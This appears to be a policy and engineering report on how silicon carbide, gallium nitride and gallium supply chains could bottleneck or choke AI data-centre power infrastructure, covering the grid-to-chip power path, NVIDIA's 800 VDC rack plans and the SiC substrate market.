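# Power electronics, wide-bandgap semiconductors and gallium as chokepoints in the AI compute supply chain

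## Background: compute, chokepoints and power semiconductors

AI accelerators, the processors used to train and run AI models, work on direct current at roughly one volt, while the grid supplies large data centres with alternating current at many thousands of volts. Much of the equipment in between is power electronics, circuits that use semiconductor switches to change the voltage or form of electric power. The newest switches are made of silicon carbide (SiC) or gallium nitride (GaN) instead of plain silicon, and nearly all the world's newly produced gallium comes from China. Judging how fast AI computing can grow, or who could slow it down, therefore requires looking at converters and metals as well as processors.

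An accelerator cannot run until it receives power in the right form. Amazon expected to receive about $5 billion of Nvidia's GB300 server racks in August 2026 and roughly $3 billion more each month after that, according to TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026), which draws on internal emails that Business Insider obtained. Amazon put some racks in warehouses because the sites they were meant for lacked the electricity to run them. 龙, in *媒体爆料：连亚马逊云都“缺电”，数十亿英伟达芯片堆在仓库积灰*, citing the same documents, adds that the buildings had spare floor space. Amazon called the storage "best business practice", and some waiting is normal when a firm orders hardware early. But rental prices suggest a real shortage. By one index, an hour on an Nvidia B200 chip cost $6.01 in October, about 40% above its January low.

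"Lack of power" is imprecise, though. Analysts at the research firm Bernstein, cited by 龙, point out that power permits, cooling, electrical equipment, construction and computing hardware all progress at different speeds. A rack can sit idle if any of these is missing, and semiconductor switches are only one part of the electrical equipment.

### Why compute governance settled on chips

Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run AI models. Compute governance is policy that steers AI development by observing, allocating or restricting that capacity. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) makes the case for compute governance by comparing compute with data, algorithms and skilled people, the other inputs to AI development. It argues that four properties make compute the easiest of these inputs to govern.

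Compute is detectable because training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips in a building that uses a lot of electricity. The paper relies on an estimate that only around 140 data centres with a capacity above 100 megawatts existed in 2023. Compute is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging its network cable or power supply. Published data and algorithms can't be controlled this way, since copying them costs almost nothing. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm.

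Quantifiability is the most straightforward of the four. An inspector can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second, how much memory it has and how fast it exchanges data with neighbouring chips. There is no comparable unit for a research team's talent.

The last property, a concentrated supply chain, strengthens the other three. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for chips at 10 nanometres and below, the leading-edge class that includes AI accelerators. To print the finest circuit patterns, TSMC depended on extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors. These shares date from 2020 to 2023 and have surely changed since, but concentration still matters because a rival needs many years and billions of dollars to reproduce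 such a step in the supply chain.

On the paper's scale of low, medium and high, compute scores high on all four properties, while data, algorithms and talent do not score high on any. These scores are judgements about compute as a whole, so they do not apply to every part inside a data centre.

This argument already uses electric power in two ways, as a sign of a large data centre and as a crude means of shutting one down. Sources disagree about how reliable the sign is. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) relies on satellites and aircraft to find large sites, since a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much power as a small city, gives off a corresponding amount of heat and needs large transmission lines. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking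 the chips instead. Around 500 data centres worldwide already exceed 10 megawatts, so a developer could spread a cluster across unremarkable buildings, and more efficient chips would make its power use even harder to detect. This objection is strong for secret projects but weaker for commercial builders, who apply openly for their grid connections.

The equipment that delivers the power has had much less study. In the essay *Yes, Transformers Are a Problem*, Dana Golden, an economist at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, argues that specialists in economic security spent years learning the supply chain for computing chips but gave far less attention to power electronics. Golden wants governments to treat the two as equally serious risks for AI. Whether they should depends partly on a distinction that current usage blurs.

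### Bottlenecks and chokepoints

A bottleneck is the input that currently limits the pace of construction, regardless of who supplies it. A chokepoint is a concentrated step in a supply chain where one state or a few firms can withhold supply. Writers often swap the two words. Axios' *It's one choke point after another in the global economy* (2026) describes analysts who use "choke point" for ordinary shortages in the AI market, including a Goldman Sachs team that applied it to strained data-centre capacity and US power shortfalls. Conversely, Marciniak's *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) treats control over "bottlenecks" as a source of political power.

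The terms "bottleneck" and "chokepoint" should remain distinct because the two problems have different remedies. More factories, more electricians or quicker permits will relieve a bottleneck, but they help with a chokepoint only if whoever controls the existing capacity does not also control the new capacity.

Grid transformers are a bottleneck. A transformer changes the voltage of alternating current using copper windings around a steel core, and buyers wait a long time for one because manufacturers build to order. Golden notes that the winding, drying and insulating require specialists at a limited number of factories. But those factories belong to competing companies in several countries, including Siemens Energy of Germany, GE Vernova of the United States and the Japanese-owned Hitachi Energy, so no single government could stop them all from selling. The grain-oriented electrical steel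 needed for the cores is closer to a chokepoint, since China makes 56% of it by Golden's figures and North America has only one producer.

Gallium is nearly the opposite case. China accounts for about 99% of primary gallium, the low-purity metal recovered from ore processing that refiners must purify for use in semiconductors. Yet the world as a whole has not obviously run short of it. After China banned exports to the United States, the price in Rotterdam rose to $687 a kilogram by May 2025, more than 150% above its earlier level, while the price inside China fell because producers there had too much. *Mineral Monopoly*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, recounts how Chinese oversupply in the 2010s helped create this concentration by driving leading producers in Britain, Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan to close.

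One test of a chokepoint is whether buyers could get the material by paying more. Golden imagines a war over Taiwan that ends Western trade with China, and expects high prices to draw copper, lithium and even most rare earths to American buyers within weeks or months. Golden expects gallium to be an exception because hardly anyone outside China produces it at any price. This thought experiment does not establish how much gallium those buyers would need. Market share alone does not determine how much power a supplier has. Marciniak also considers switching costs, inventories, and the time needed to qualify a new supplier or build new capacity.

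Bottlenecks vary by date and place. Electricity may be plentiful in a country while one region lacks the substations and lines to deliver it, as Marciniak observes. This helps explain forecasts that appear to conflict. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judges that energy will probably not stop compute from growing before the end of the decade, since US construction should support training runs on the scale of 10 gigawatts. Morgan Stanley expects that by 2028 US data-centre developers will lack about a third of the power implied by the bank's forecast of chip sales, according to 卜 in *AI芯片越造越多，数据中心电却不够用*. Both forecasts could be right, because the first concerns the largest single project and the second concerns all developers' plans combined. In that case, many firms would wait for power while the largest training runs went ahead.

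### What a bandgap is and why its width matters

Engineers want SiC and GaN for their wide bandgaps. Electrons in a solid can have only certain energies, which fall into bands. Two of these bands matter here. Electrons in the lower band are tied up in the bonds between atoms, while those in the upper band move through the crystal and carry current. The bandgap is the energy an electron needs to get from the lower band to the upper. Physicists measure it in electronvolts (eV). One electronvolt is the energy an electron gains when it crosses a potential difference of one volt. Silicon has a bandgap of about 1.1 eV. The form of SiC used in power devices has a bandgap of about 3.3 eV and GaN has one of about 3.4 eV, so both count as wide-bandgap semiconductors.

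When a power switch is off, it has to block the full voltage across a layer called the drift region. The voltage creates an electric field that accelerates any stray electron in the layer. If the electron gains enough energy before it collides with an atom, it knocks a second electron out of its bond. The two then free others, and the resulting avalanche of current means the switch can no longer block the voltage. In a material with a wider bandgap, an electron needs more energy to free another, so the material can withstand a stronger field. Intal and Ebong (2026), in *GaN Power Devices and Converter Architectures for AI Data Centers*, put the limit for GaN at about 3.0 to 3.5 million volts per centimetre. The limit for silicon is about 0.3 million.

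The thickness of the device follows from that limit. In the simplest textbook model, the field falls evenly from its peak to zero across the drift region, and the thickness $W$ that can block a voltage $V$ is

$$W = \frac{2V}{E_c},$$

where $E_c$ is the strongest field the material can take. Blocking 650 volts takes about 43 micrometres of silicon but only about 4 of GaN. The thinner layer can also hold more dopant, the added atoms that supply mobile electrons, and the two effects multiply. For one unit of area, the resistance of an ideal drift region when the switch is on comes to

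$$R = \frac{4V^2}{\varepsilon\,\mu\,E_c^3},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the permittivity of the material, which relates electric field to charge, and $\mu$ is the mobility of its electrons, or how easily they move. A tenfold stronger field would cut the resistance a thousandfold if nothing else changed. Real devices fall well short of this. Intal and Ebong stress that contacts, the channel and the package add resistance of their own, and that trapped charge and heat raise it further in GaN transistors as they switch. The $V^2$ in the formula also explains why silicon remains a respectable choice at low voltages, where the drift region contributes little resistance to begin with.

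Switching loss occurs while a switch is turning on or off, when it has both voltage across it and current through it. The product of the two is the power lost as heat. A switch wastes little energy when fully on, because there is hardly any voltage across it, or when fully off, because hardly any current flows. A wide-bandgap switch can be smaller for the same resistance, so less charge has to move in and out of it and the transition is shorter. The usual silicon power transistor also contains a built-in diode, which the common type of GaN transistor lacks. In many circuits, the charge stored in this diode has to clear on each cycle, which wastes energy.

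Designers can use this advantage to reduce heat at the same switching frequency, or to raise the frequency and use smaller coils and capacitors, since these then store energy for less time in each cycle. As an example of reduced heat, Golden cites backup power systems with SiC, which reach efficiencies of up to 98%, compared with 94 to 96% for silicon designs. At a load of 100 megawatts, that means losing about 2 megawatts instead of 4 to 6.

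SiC and GaN have almost the same bandgap, so their different uses come from how the devices are built and how they shed heat. Most commercial GaN transistors are lateral, meaning that current runs along a thin layer near the surface, and they are usually built on silicon wafers. Blocking more voltage requires a wider device, which takes up more wafer area. SiC power transistors conduct vertically through the crystal, so they can block more voltage with a thicker layer instead of a wider device. SiC also conducts heat better than either GaN or silicon.

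Intal and Ebong place established GaN products at about 100 to 650 volts, where fast switching matters most, and silicon carbide at 650 volts, 1,200 volts and above. They reject any single dividing line, and vertical GaN devices could extend GaN's range to higher voltages if makers can reduce the cost of GaN wafers and control their defects. Data centres will have uses for both materials as they adopt 800 VDC, the distribution of direct current at 800 volts inside the building. For supply, the voltage ranges matter less than the fact that silicon carbide contains no gallium.

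### What an analyst must ask about any input

The same six questions apply to a metal, a wafer or a finished converter.

- Where do builders use it? A part that every server rack requires carries a different risk from one that appears only in a new and optional design.
- Who makes it, at each stage? Shares do not transfer from one stage to the next. CSIS's *Gallium Nitride* correctly gives China 98% of primary gallium production and later turns this into 98% "of the GaN market". In finished GaN devices, the leading Chinese maker, Innoscience, has a share of nearly 30%, by figures that Golden takes from the research firm TrendForce.
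- How much do data centres need? A percentage of world output cannot answer this. The analyst needs grams per device and devices per megawatt.
- What can replace it, and at what cost? Golden thinks SiC could stand in for GaN in solid-state transformers, which use semiconductor switches to do the work of a conventional transformer. Older silicon designs may also do, with more heat and bulk.
- How long would the replacement take? A new supplier has to build capacity and pass its customers' tests. Stocks in hand count against that delay, because a cut that ends before the stocks run out stops nothing.
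- Who can withhold it? Concentration only makes this possible. The supplier also needs the legal means to stop sales, a way to keep third countries from reselling, and a willingness to bear the lost income and whatever the buyers do in return.

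## Map the power path from the grid to the processor

A data centre's reliance on silicon carbide or gallium nitride depends on which of its converters use them. Power passes through seven main pieces of equipment between the grid and a processor: a transformer, switchgear, a backup supply, a rectifier in the rack, a copper bus, an intermediate converter and a regulator beside the chip. The transformer, switchgear and bus carry the power without semiconductor switches. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026), a review from Aalborg University in Denmark, describes the path as a cascade in which the voltage falls and the current rises. Power is voltage times current, so a megawatt that flows through a thin cable at the site boundary needs heavy copper bars at the racks.

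### From the substation to the rack

A large site usually takes power from the transmission network at more than 100,000 volts. A substation transformer lowers this to a medium voltage, which is 34,500 volts at many of the largest AI sites. A smaller transformer near the building then lowers it to 480 volts in the United States and about 415 volts in many other countries. In both transformers, alternating current in one winding magnetises a steel core, and the changing field induces a voltage in a second winding in proportion to that winding's number of turns.

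Switchgear comes before and after these transformers. Its breakers and disconnects isolate a fault or let technicians work safely, normally by moving metal contacts apart. An electric arc forms between the contacts as they open. Alternating current helps put out the arc because the current drops to zero 100 or 120 times a second.

The backup supply keeps the servers running on batteries until the grid recovers or generators start. In the common "double conversion" design, it converts alternating current to direct current, connects the batteries at that stage, and then converts the power back to alternating current. All the power goes through both conversions even when the grid is working normally. According to Song and colleagues, backup supplies mainly use insulated-gate bipolar transistors (IGBTs), silicon switches that handle high voltages but run at only tens of thousands of cycles per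 second. Some newer backup systems use SiC instead.

The rectifier sits in the rack, in a unit called a power shelf. NVIDIA's current shelf holds six power supplies and delivers about 110 kilowatts. Each supply's first circuit draws current in step with the grid's voltage wave, which is called power-factor correction, and produces direct current at several hundred volts. A second circuit lowers that to 54 volts through a small isolating transformer. Intal and Ebong consider GaN particularly effective in both circuits. But SiC also suits the higher-voltage part, and silicon is still competitive where cost matters more than size, so the material varies by maker and model.

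### From the rack bus to the chip

Copper bars carry the 54-volt current up and down the rack. Many engineers call this a 48-volt bus, after its nominal rating. Designers chose this range because safety rules treat direct current below about 60 volts as comparatively safe to touch. An intermediate converter on each server tray lowers the voltage to about 12 volts, using silicon or GaN switches.

The last converter, the voltage regulator, supplies the processor at about one volt. A processor that uses 1,000 watts at one volt draws 1,000 amperes. At that current, a resistance of a tenth of a milliohm would waste 100 watts, so the regulator must be very close to the chip. It must also respond in less than a microsecond when the processor's workload changes. Most regulators use silicon, though GaN could make their coils and capacitors smaller. Song and colleagues describe designs that put the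 regulators underneath the processor to shorten the path further.

### What 800 volts changes

NVIDIA's racks use more power with each generation because the company has to pack graphics processors closer together to put more of them in one tightly connected group. NVLink, which connects the processors, runs over copper, and its signals can travel only a short distance.

The bus has to carry the resulting current. For a power $P$ delivered at a voltage $V$ through a conductor of resistance $R$, the current and the heat lost in the conductor are

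$$I = \frac{P}{V}, \qquad P_{\text{loss}} = I^2R = \left(\frac{P}{V}\right)^2 R.$$

One megawatt requires about 18,500 amperes at 54 volts and 1,250 amperes at 800 volts, a 14.8-fold reduction. Since resistive loss depends on the square of the current, it falls about 220-fold in the same conductor.

That 220-fold figure is correct but misleading, because the bus wastes little power to begin with. NVIDIA estimates that a one-megawatt rack at 54 volts would need up to 200 kilograms of copper busbar. If this copper formed two bars, each two metres long, to carry the current out and back, their combined resistance would be about 12 millionths of an ohm. Even if the full current ran the whole length of both bars, they would lose about 4.2 kilowatts, or 0.4% of the rack's power. At 800 volts the same bars would lose about 19 watts, so the higher voltage saves at most 0.4% of the electricity.

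Designers would not keep 200 kilograms of copper for so small a current. If they thin the bars until each square millimetre carries as much current as before, the copper falls to about 14 kilograms and their resistance rises 14.8-fold. The loss is then about 290 watts, a roughly 15-fold reduction instead of 220-fold, because most of the improvement has been used to save metal.

The gain is even smaller for the cables that cross the building because they already run at 415 or 480 volts. Song and colleagues cite an NVIDIA figure of 45% less copper for 800 VDC than for 415 volts of alternating current, and a rough calculation supports it. To deliver a megawatt, three-phase alternating current at 415 volts needs about 1,390 amperes in each of three conductors, while 800 VDC needs 1,250 amperes in each of two. With equal current per square millimetre, 800 VDC uses 40% less copper, and the gap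 would widen if the alternating-current system had a neutral wire. The same calculation gives a saving of only 31% against the 480 volts common in the United States.

Space is a stronger reason to change. NVIDIA's engineers calculate that 54-volt power shelves for a one-megawatt rack would take up as much as 64 rack units, or 2.8 metres, which is taller than an ordinary rack. Song and colleagues likewise conclude that rising current is driving the redesign more than efficiency is.

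Conversion losses remain at any bus voltage. The efficiency of the whole path is the product of its stages' efficiencies, so seven conversions at 97% each would deliver only 81% of the power. Nexithon Technologies' *79.8% to 93.8%* (2026) takes its title from the efficiencies that the energy research firm Enverus modelled for a conventional data centre and one that uses 800 VDC, respectively. These figures look optimistic if they cover the whole path to the processor. A conventional path has about seven conversions: two in transformers, two in the backup supply, and one each in the rack rectifier, the intermediate converter and the regulator. They would have to average 96.8% to reach 79.8% overall. Removing two of them at the same average efficiency would raise the total to about 85%. Reaching 93.8% would require the remaining five to average 98.7%, so more than half of the modelled gain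 would have to come from better converters. NVIDIA is more careful on its product page, promising fewer stages only if the facility's design permits.

### NVIDIA's rack generations and deployment options

*800 VDC Architecture*, a 2026 NVIDIA white paper by Huntington and Tu, describes how the company expects to get there. The first generation of rack power supports up to 145 kilowatts, which requires about 2,700 amperes on the 54-volt bus. The next supports 330 kilowatts, or about 6,100 amperes. It arrived with Vera Rubin NVL72, the current rack system, which accepts either alternating current or 800 VDC. A later generation with fully liquid-cooled power shelves will keep the 54-volt bus and reach 570 kilowatts, or about 10,600 amperes.

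NVIDIA plans to introduce a native 800 VDC rack only after that. This rack would take 800 volts directly from the building and lower the voltage as close to the processors as possible. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Moves 800 VDC Power Architecture from Concept to Production* puts the limit for such racks at one megawatt. NVIDIA therefore has a design that doesn't require 800 volts inside the rack, even at almost four times the power of its first generation.

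Data-centre owners can bring in 800 VDC at different points in the building. Huntington and Tu call these Options A, B and C, and stress that an operator does not have to go through them in order.

**Option A** puts a power rack next to the computing racks. It takes in alternating current at 415 to 480 volts and supplies about 660 kilowatts of direct current at 800 volts, enough for two Vera Rubin racks. A shelf in each computing rack then lowers the 800 volts to 54, and the rest of the path is unchanged. Huntington and Tu expected production to start in the third quarter of 2026.

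This arrangement adds a conversion. Existing racks use one power supply to convert 480 volts AC to 54 volts, while Option A uses one supply to reach 800 volts and another to lower the voltage again. The white paper gives a rating of 15 kilowatts for each additional supply, so a megawatt of computing needs about 67 of them before spares. An early move to 800 VDC can therefore increase the number of power semiconductors in a data centre.

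The power rack frees room in the computing rack and provides a place for batteries. The optional battery units supply 80 kilowatts for 60 seconds. Each main power supply also stores 1,200 joules, about 66 milliseconds of its full output, to smooth sudden swings in power demand when thousands of processors start and stop work together. In *Why Scaling AI Compute Performance Requires a New Power Architecture*, NVIDIA says the power rack needs no changes to a building's electrical system. According to the white paper, however, owners must find extra floor space, manage 12 to 24 heavy cables for each power rack, and perhaps check whether the row has enough capacity.

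**Option B** moves the rectifiers to a power centre at the end of a row, with an output of up to 2 megawatts. An overhead bus distributes 800 VDC to the racks, and the upstream equipment does not change. The power centre can use SiC modules from the power rack or a large IGBT rectifier derived from existing backup systems. Huntington and Tu expect deployment in the third quarter of 2027 at the earliest.

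**Option C** serves a whole data hall from outdoor power blocks of about 4.8 megawatts, which convert medium-voltage power to 800 VDC. Each block can contain either a conventional transformer followed by rectifiers or a solid-state transformer. Four blocks make up a standard unit of about 20 megawatts, which a developer can repeat across a campus.

Faults are harder to interrupt with direct current because the current never drops to zero by itself, so an arc can keep burning between a breaker's opening contacts. Solid-state breakers solve this by using semiconductor switches to stop a fault in less than a millisecond, whereas a mechanical breaker may need up to 20 milliseconds. NVIDIA is developing a 125-ampere version and a 1,250-ampere version, the latter matching the current of a one-megawatt rack. These would put semiconductors in a part of the power path that previously had none. Early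 installations will mostly use mechanical breakers because the supply, certification and cost of solid-state ones remain uncertain.

Huntington and Tu say that 800 VDC complements the existing 415- and 480-volt systems and is not meant to replace them. They expect both to coexist for the foreseeable future. Alternating current remains the default in NVIDIA's reference design, so a shortage of 800-volt equipment would not by itself prevent a company from installing Vera Rubin racks.

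### Whether the schedule has held

Power racks seem to be arriving roughly on time, though in small numbers. The best evidence comes from Delta Electronics, a Taiwanese manufacturer of power equipment. The trade press calls its 800-volt products HVDC, for high-voltage direct current, a term that grid engineers use for transmission lines at far higher voltages. In early July, the trade publication Digitimes expected power racks to reach selected customers in the second half of the year (Tu, 2026, *HVDC power to ramp up in 2H26*). By the end of the month, Delta was forecasting shipments in the fourth quarter (Tu, 2026, *Delta Electronics eyes HVDC shipments in 4Q26, scale-up in 2027*). Days later, its chairman, Ping Cheng, said that the products had reached the shipment stage (Tu, 2026, *Delta's move into HVDC signals a shift in AI data-center power*). Delta's forecast and Cheng's statement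 may refer to different products, or one may refer to early deliveries and the other to commercial ones. Delta expects larger volumes only in 2027.

Cheng was more cautious in October. *Power shortages slow AI data-center builds as Delta expands HVDC, SOFC* (Tu, 2026) quotes him telling investors that US builders lack both electricity and technicians trained in high-voltage direct current, which makes delivery dates harder to predict. The shortage of technicians is a drawback of the new design that NVIDIA's efficiency figures don't include.

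The schedule for native 800-volt racks is in dispute. In October 2025, NVIDIA presented 800 VDC as the power system for Kyber, its planned 2027 rack for Rubin Ultra processors. Foxconn was already building a 40-megawatt data centre in Taiwan for the new voltage. But in July 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Kyber had been delayed to 2028. The Next Web's *Nvidia's Kyber AI rack slips to 2028* attributes the delay to the midplane, a circuit board that connects the parts of the rack and has proved hard to manufacture. *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) reports that NVIDIA also dropped a stopgap design after customers objected.

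NVIDIA denied the delay and said its roadmap had not changed (Li, 2026, *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline*). Two weeks later, *Nvidia 800V HVDC enters production in 1Q27, Delta set for 2Q ramp* (Chen, 2026) relayed a SemiAnalysis forecast that large-scale use of native 800-volt power could slip beyond 2028. The early 2027 production date in Chen's headline does not necessarily contradict this forecast, since production can start long before most customers install the equipment. An analyst should assume that few native 800-volt racks will run before 2028. A circuit board reportedly caused the delay, so the delay is not evidence of a SiC or GaN shortage.

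Meanwhile, NVIDIA (2026) announced in May that Vera Rubin, the rack that works with either form of power, was ramping into full production. Its success will be weak evidence of demand for 800-volt equipment unless buyers also disclose which power input they chose.

### How a solid-state transformer works

A conventional transformer is large because the grid's frequency is low. For a sinusoidal voltage, the standard design equation is

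$$V = 4.44\, f N B A,$$

where $V$ is the voltage across a winding, $f$ the frequency, $N$ the number of turns, $B$ the peak magnetic flux density in the core and $A$ the core's cross-section. At a fixed voltage and flux density, raising the frequency from 60 to 20,000 cycles per second cuts the required product of turns and core area by a factor of 333. Real transformers shrink less, because cores suited to high frequencies tolerate weaker magnetic fields and the insulation still has to withstand the same voltage.

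A solid-state transformer exploits this by changing the frequency electronically. Switches first turn the incoming alternating current into direct current. More switches chop that into a rapidly alternating wave, which passes through a small transformer that changes the voltage and keeps the two sides electrically separate. A final set of switches turns the transformer's output into direct current at 800 volts. The unit can also regulate its output and limit the current in a fault by adjusting the timing of the switches.

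No ordinary switch can block 34,500 volts alone, so designers use many identical cells. They connect the inputs in series to split the voltage and the outputs in parallel to add the currents. Each cell might handle 800 volts, which is well within the rating of 1,200-volt SiC devices. A three-phase supply at 13,800 volts peaks at about 11,300 volts per phase, so it needs at least 15 of these cells per phase, or 45 in all. At 34,500 volts, the peak is about 28,200 volts per phase and the total rises to 108. Switches with higher voltage ratings would reduce the number of cells.

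Song and colleagues point out that even when the voltage is divided among cells, the insulation barrier inside each cell's transformer may still have to withstand the full operating voltage. Each additional cell then needs another thick barrier, which limits how small the whole unit can be. This helps to explain why most commercial solid-state transformers accept inputs of only about 15,000 volts, while many large AI sites distribute power at 34,500 volts. Huntington and Tu expect the next generation, intended to convert directly from the higher voltage, towards 2029. The common specification that NVIDIA, Google and Microsoft are developing was only at version 0.3 in July 2026.

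A mature solid-state transformer would replace both the medium-voltage transformer and the rectifiers that produce 800 VDC. Batteries could connect to the 800-volt bus through their own converter, so the backup supply would no longer need to turn direct current back into alternating current. The substation transformer, with its long delivery times, would remain, as would every converter between 800 volts and the chip. Unlike the copper-and-steel transformer it replaces, the solid-state transformer would pass all of its power through several sets of semiconductor switches.

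### When each stage comes to depend on SiC or GaN

A stage depends on these materials when operators cannot choose a silicon version of the equipment planned for it. By that standard, dependence is limited in 2026 because operators can still feed their racks with alternating current. The 800-volt converters inside the racks are the least certain case. Their voltage and switching speed favour wide-bandgap devices, but the white paper does not specify a material. SiC devices rated at 1,200 volts can take the 800-volt input directly, and GaN transistors rated at 650 volts can share it if designers connect converter cells in series. The dates below are therefore the earliest at which dependence is likely, and they apply only to sites that adopt the equipment.

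| Stage | Typical voltage | Switch material | Likely dependence on SiC or GaN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substation transformer | Over 100 kV to 34.5 kV AC | None | None planned |
| Medium-voltage transformer | 34.5 kV to 415–480 V AC | None | Around 2029, if a solid-state transformer replaces it |
| Switchgear | That of the circuit it protects | None in mechanical breakers | No date; solid-state breakers would add semiconductors |
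| Backup supply | 415–480 V AC, with DC batteries | Mostly silicon IGBTs, some SiC | None; silicon is available |
| Conventional rack rectifier | 415–480 V AC to 54 V DC | Silicon, SiC or GaN | Varies by model; no general date |
| Power rack (Option A) | 415–480 V AC to 800 V DC | SiC | Second half of 2026 |
| Row power centre (Option B) | 415–480 V AC to 800 V DC | SiC or silicon IGBTs | None; both versions planned for 2027 |
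| 54-volt bus | 54 V DC | None | None |
| Converter for 800 V input in current racks | 800 V to 54 V DC | Probably SiC or GaN | Second half of 2026 |
| Converter in native 800 V racks | 800 V DC to a lower voltage near the chip | Probably SiC or GaN | 2027 on NVIDIA's plan; at scale after 2028 on SemiAnalysis's forecast |
| Intermediate converter | 54 V to about 12 V DC | Silicon or GaN | None; silicon is available |
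| Regulator beside the chip | About 12 V to 1 V DC | Mostly silicon | None; silicon is available |

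## Trace silicon carbide and gallium nitride devices to their makers

Silicon carbide and gallium nitride devices reach data centres through very different supply chains. The hard part of making a silicon carbide device is growing a thick crystal that can be sliced into wafers. Gallium nitride makers avoid that problem by growing a film a few thousandths of a millimetre thick on an ordinary silicon wafer. Different firms therefore have the most control over each chain, and a supply cut in one would not necessarily affect the other.

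### From silicon carbide powder to a power module

Silicon carbide starts as a powder of silicon and carbon, two elements too abundant for any country to withhold. Turning the powder into a single crystal is much harder. Chipmakers slowly pull ordinary silicon crystals from molten silicon, but silicon carbide turns straight into vapour at normal pressure instead of melting, so growers use physical vapour transport. They heat the powder to about 2,200°C in a closed graphite container, and the vapour drifts to a slightly cooler seed crystal, where it solidifies and extends the seed's pattern of atoms.

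The crystal grows only a fraction of a millimetre an hour. A larger temperature difference would speed up growth but would also strain the crystal and cause more defects. Conditions have to stay steady because silicon carbide can form more than 200 crystal structures, and makers of power devices want only one.

At 0.2 millimetres an hour, a furnace grows about 34 millimetres of crystal in a week. If each wafer is half a millimetre thick and each cut destroys another 0.2 millimetres, that crystal yields at most 48 wafers before rejects. With heating and cooling, one crystal takes one to two weeks, whereas a silicon crystal more than a metre long takes a few days.

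Workers then slice the crystal, grind the slices and polish them into substrates, the wafers on which manufacturers build devices. This stage is also slow and wasteful because the material is so hard. *英飞凌续约Wolfspeed*, an October 2026 article on the Chinese technology site TMTPost, describes defects that can spoil a wafer, such as tiny hollow tubes and misplaced layers of atoms. Some of these defects make a finished switch leak current or fail below its rated voltage.

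The next step is epitaxy, the growth of a thin crystalline layer on the substrate. This layer becomes the device's drift region, so its thickness and doping must be uniform across the wafer. A chip factory then turns the coated wafer into switches. For high-power equipment, a packaging plant mounts several switches in a module, which connects and insulates them and carries away their heat.

The industry is moving from 150-millimetre (six-inch) wafers to 200-millimetre (eight-inch) ones. The larger wafer has 1.78 times the area, but growers must readjust the temperature and vapour flow for a wider crystal, and there is more area in which a defect can occur. Slow crystal growth does not make substrates scarce, because firms can install more furnaces and run them side by side, as many have done.

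### SICC overtakes Wolfspeed in substrates

TrendForce (2025), a market research firm whose method is not public, estimated these shares of the substrate market for 2024:

| Firm | Country | Share in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Wolfspeed | United States | 33.7% |
| TanKeBlue | China | 17.3% |
| SICC | China | 17.1% |
| Coherent | United States | 13.9% |
| All others | Various | 18.0% |

American firms therefore had at least 47.6% of the market and Chinese firms at least 34.4%. A year later SICC ranked first. According to TMTPost, it had 27.6% of the 2025 market for conductive substrates, the kind that power devices use, and 51.3% of the 200-millimetre part of that market. TMTPost does not name who compiled these figures.

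China Daily's *Jinan-based SICC crowns global SiC substrate market* (2026), a text from the government of SICC's home city, gives the same 51.3% but presents an almost identical 27.5% as SICC's share of 150-millimetre wafers alone. That is hard to accept, because SICC's overall share must lie between its shares of the two sizes, and so would be above 27.5% unless hardly anyone bought 200-millimetre wafers. TMTPost's version doesn't have this problem. In the trade press, the headline of Li's *China's SiC race shifts from EVs to AI data centers* (2026) also puts SICC ahead. Still, the 2024 and 2025 figures may come from different researchers, so the size of SICC's one-year gain is uncertain.

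Chinese firms are also advancing in epitaxy. *Power SiC growth picks up pace driven by auto, industrial and AI*, from the power electronics trade fair PCIM, lists EpiWorld and TYSiC among the suppliers gaining share. Device production is more widely spread. Infineon of Germany makes silicon carbide switches in Austria and Malaysia, and Bosch makes them in Germany. ROHM of Japan covers every stage from its own wafers to finished modules, according to TrendForce's *Breaking Through the AI Power Wall*. TrendForce also reports that STMicroelectronics, a French-Italian firm, has a joint venture in China and planned to start making its own substrates in Italy in 2026.

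The silicon carbide chain is therefore most concentrated at the substrate, especially at the 200-millimetre size, where one Chinese firm has about half the market, but large buyers have prepared for disruption. Infineon has bought from SICC since 2023 and gave it a supplier award in September 2026. Two weeks later it extended its supply contract with Wolfspeed from 150- to 200-millimetre wafers. Approving a new supplier is slow because the buyer must examine the material, grow epitaxial layers on it, build devices and test their reliability. A buyer that has already approved two suppliers can move orders between them much sooner, provided the second supplier is still in business.

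### How a glut bankrupted Wolfspeed

Wolfspeed, based in North Carolina, sells substrates and makes its own devices. It expected electric cars to need far more of both, so it built a materials plant in Siler City, North Carolina, and expanded its Mohawk Valley chip factory in New York. TMTPost, citing the company's annual report, says most of this work was finished by mid-2025.

By then the market had turned. Chen (2026) reports in *SiC substrate capacity expansion continued* that substrate makers had greatly expanded capacity, but carmakers bought fewer silicon carbide devices than expected, and substrate prices collapsed from 2024 onwards. Device makers also had too much stock and half-used factories, according to TechInsights' *Power SiC 2025-2031* (2026). Chinese producers kept cutting prices even when they earned almost nothing on each wafer. In the title of *How China's subsidized SiC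 boom is driving global prices to the floor*, Huang (2026) attributes this to state support. Weak car demand would have hurt Wolfspeed anyway, but the Chinese expansion also reduced what it earned on the wafers it did sell, just as it had to pay for its new plants.

Wolfspeed went bankrupt in 2025, and its reorganisation plan took effect on 29 September. The plan cancelled the old shares and gave their holders about 1.3 million new ones. Renesas, a Japanese chipmaker and creditor, received 16.85 million. These details come from secwatch.observer's *Wolfspeed emerges from bankruptcy; pro forma FY2026 net loss $665.9M, revenue $665.1M* (2026), a machine-written summary of a company filing. The company's adjusted loss for fiscal 2026 was about as large as its revenue.

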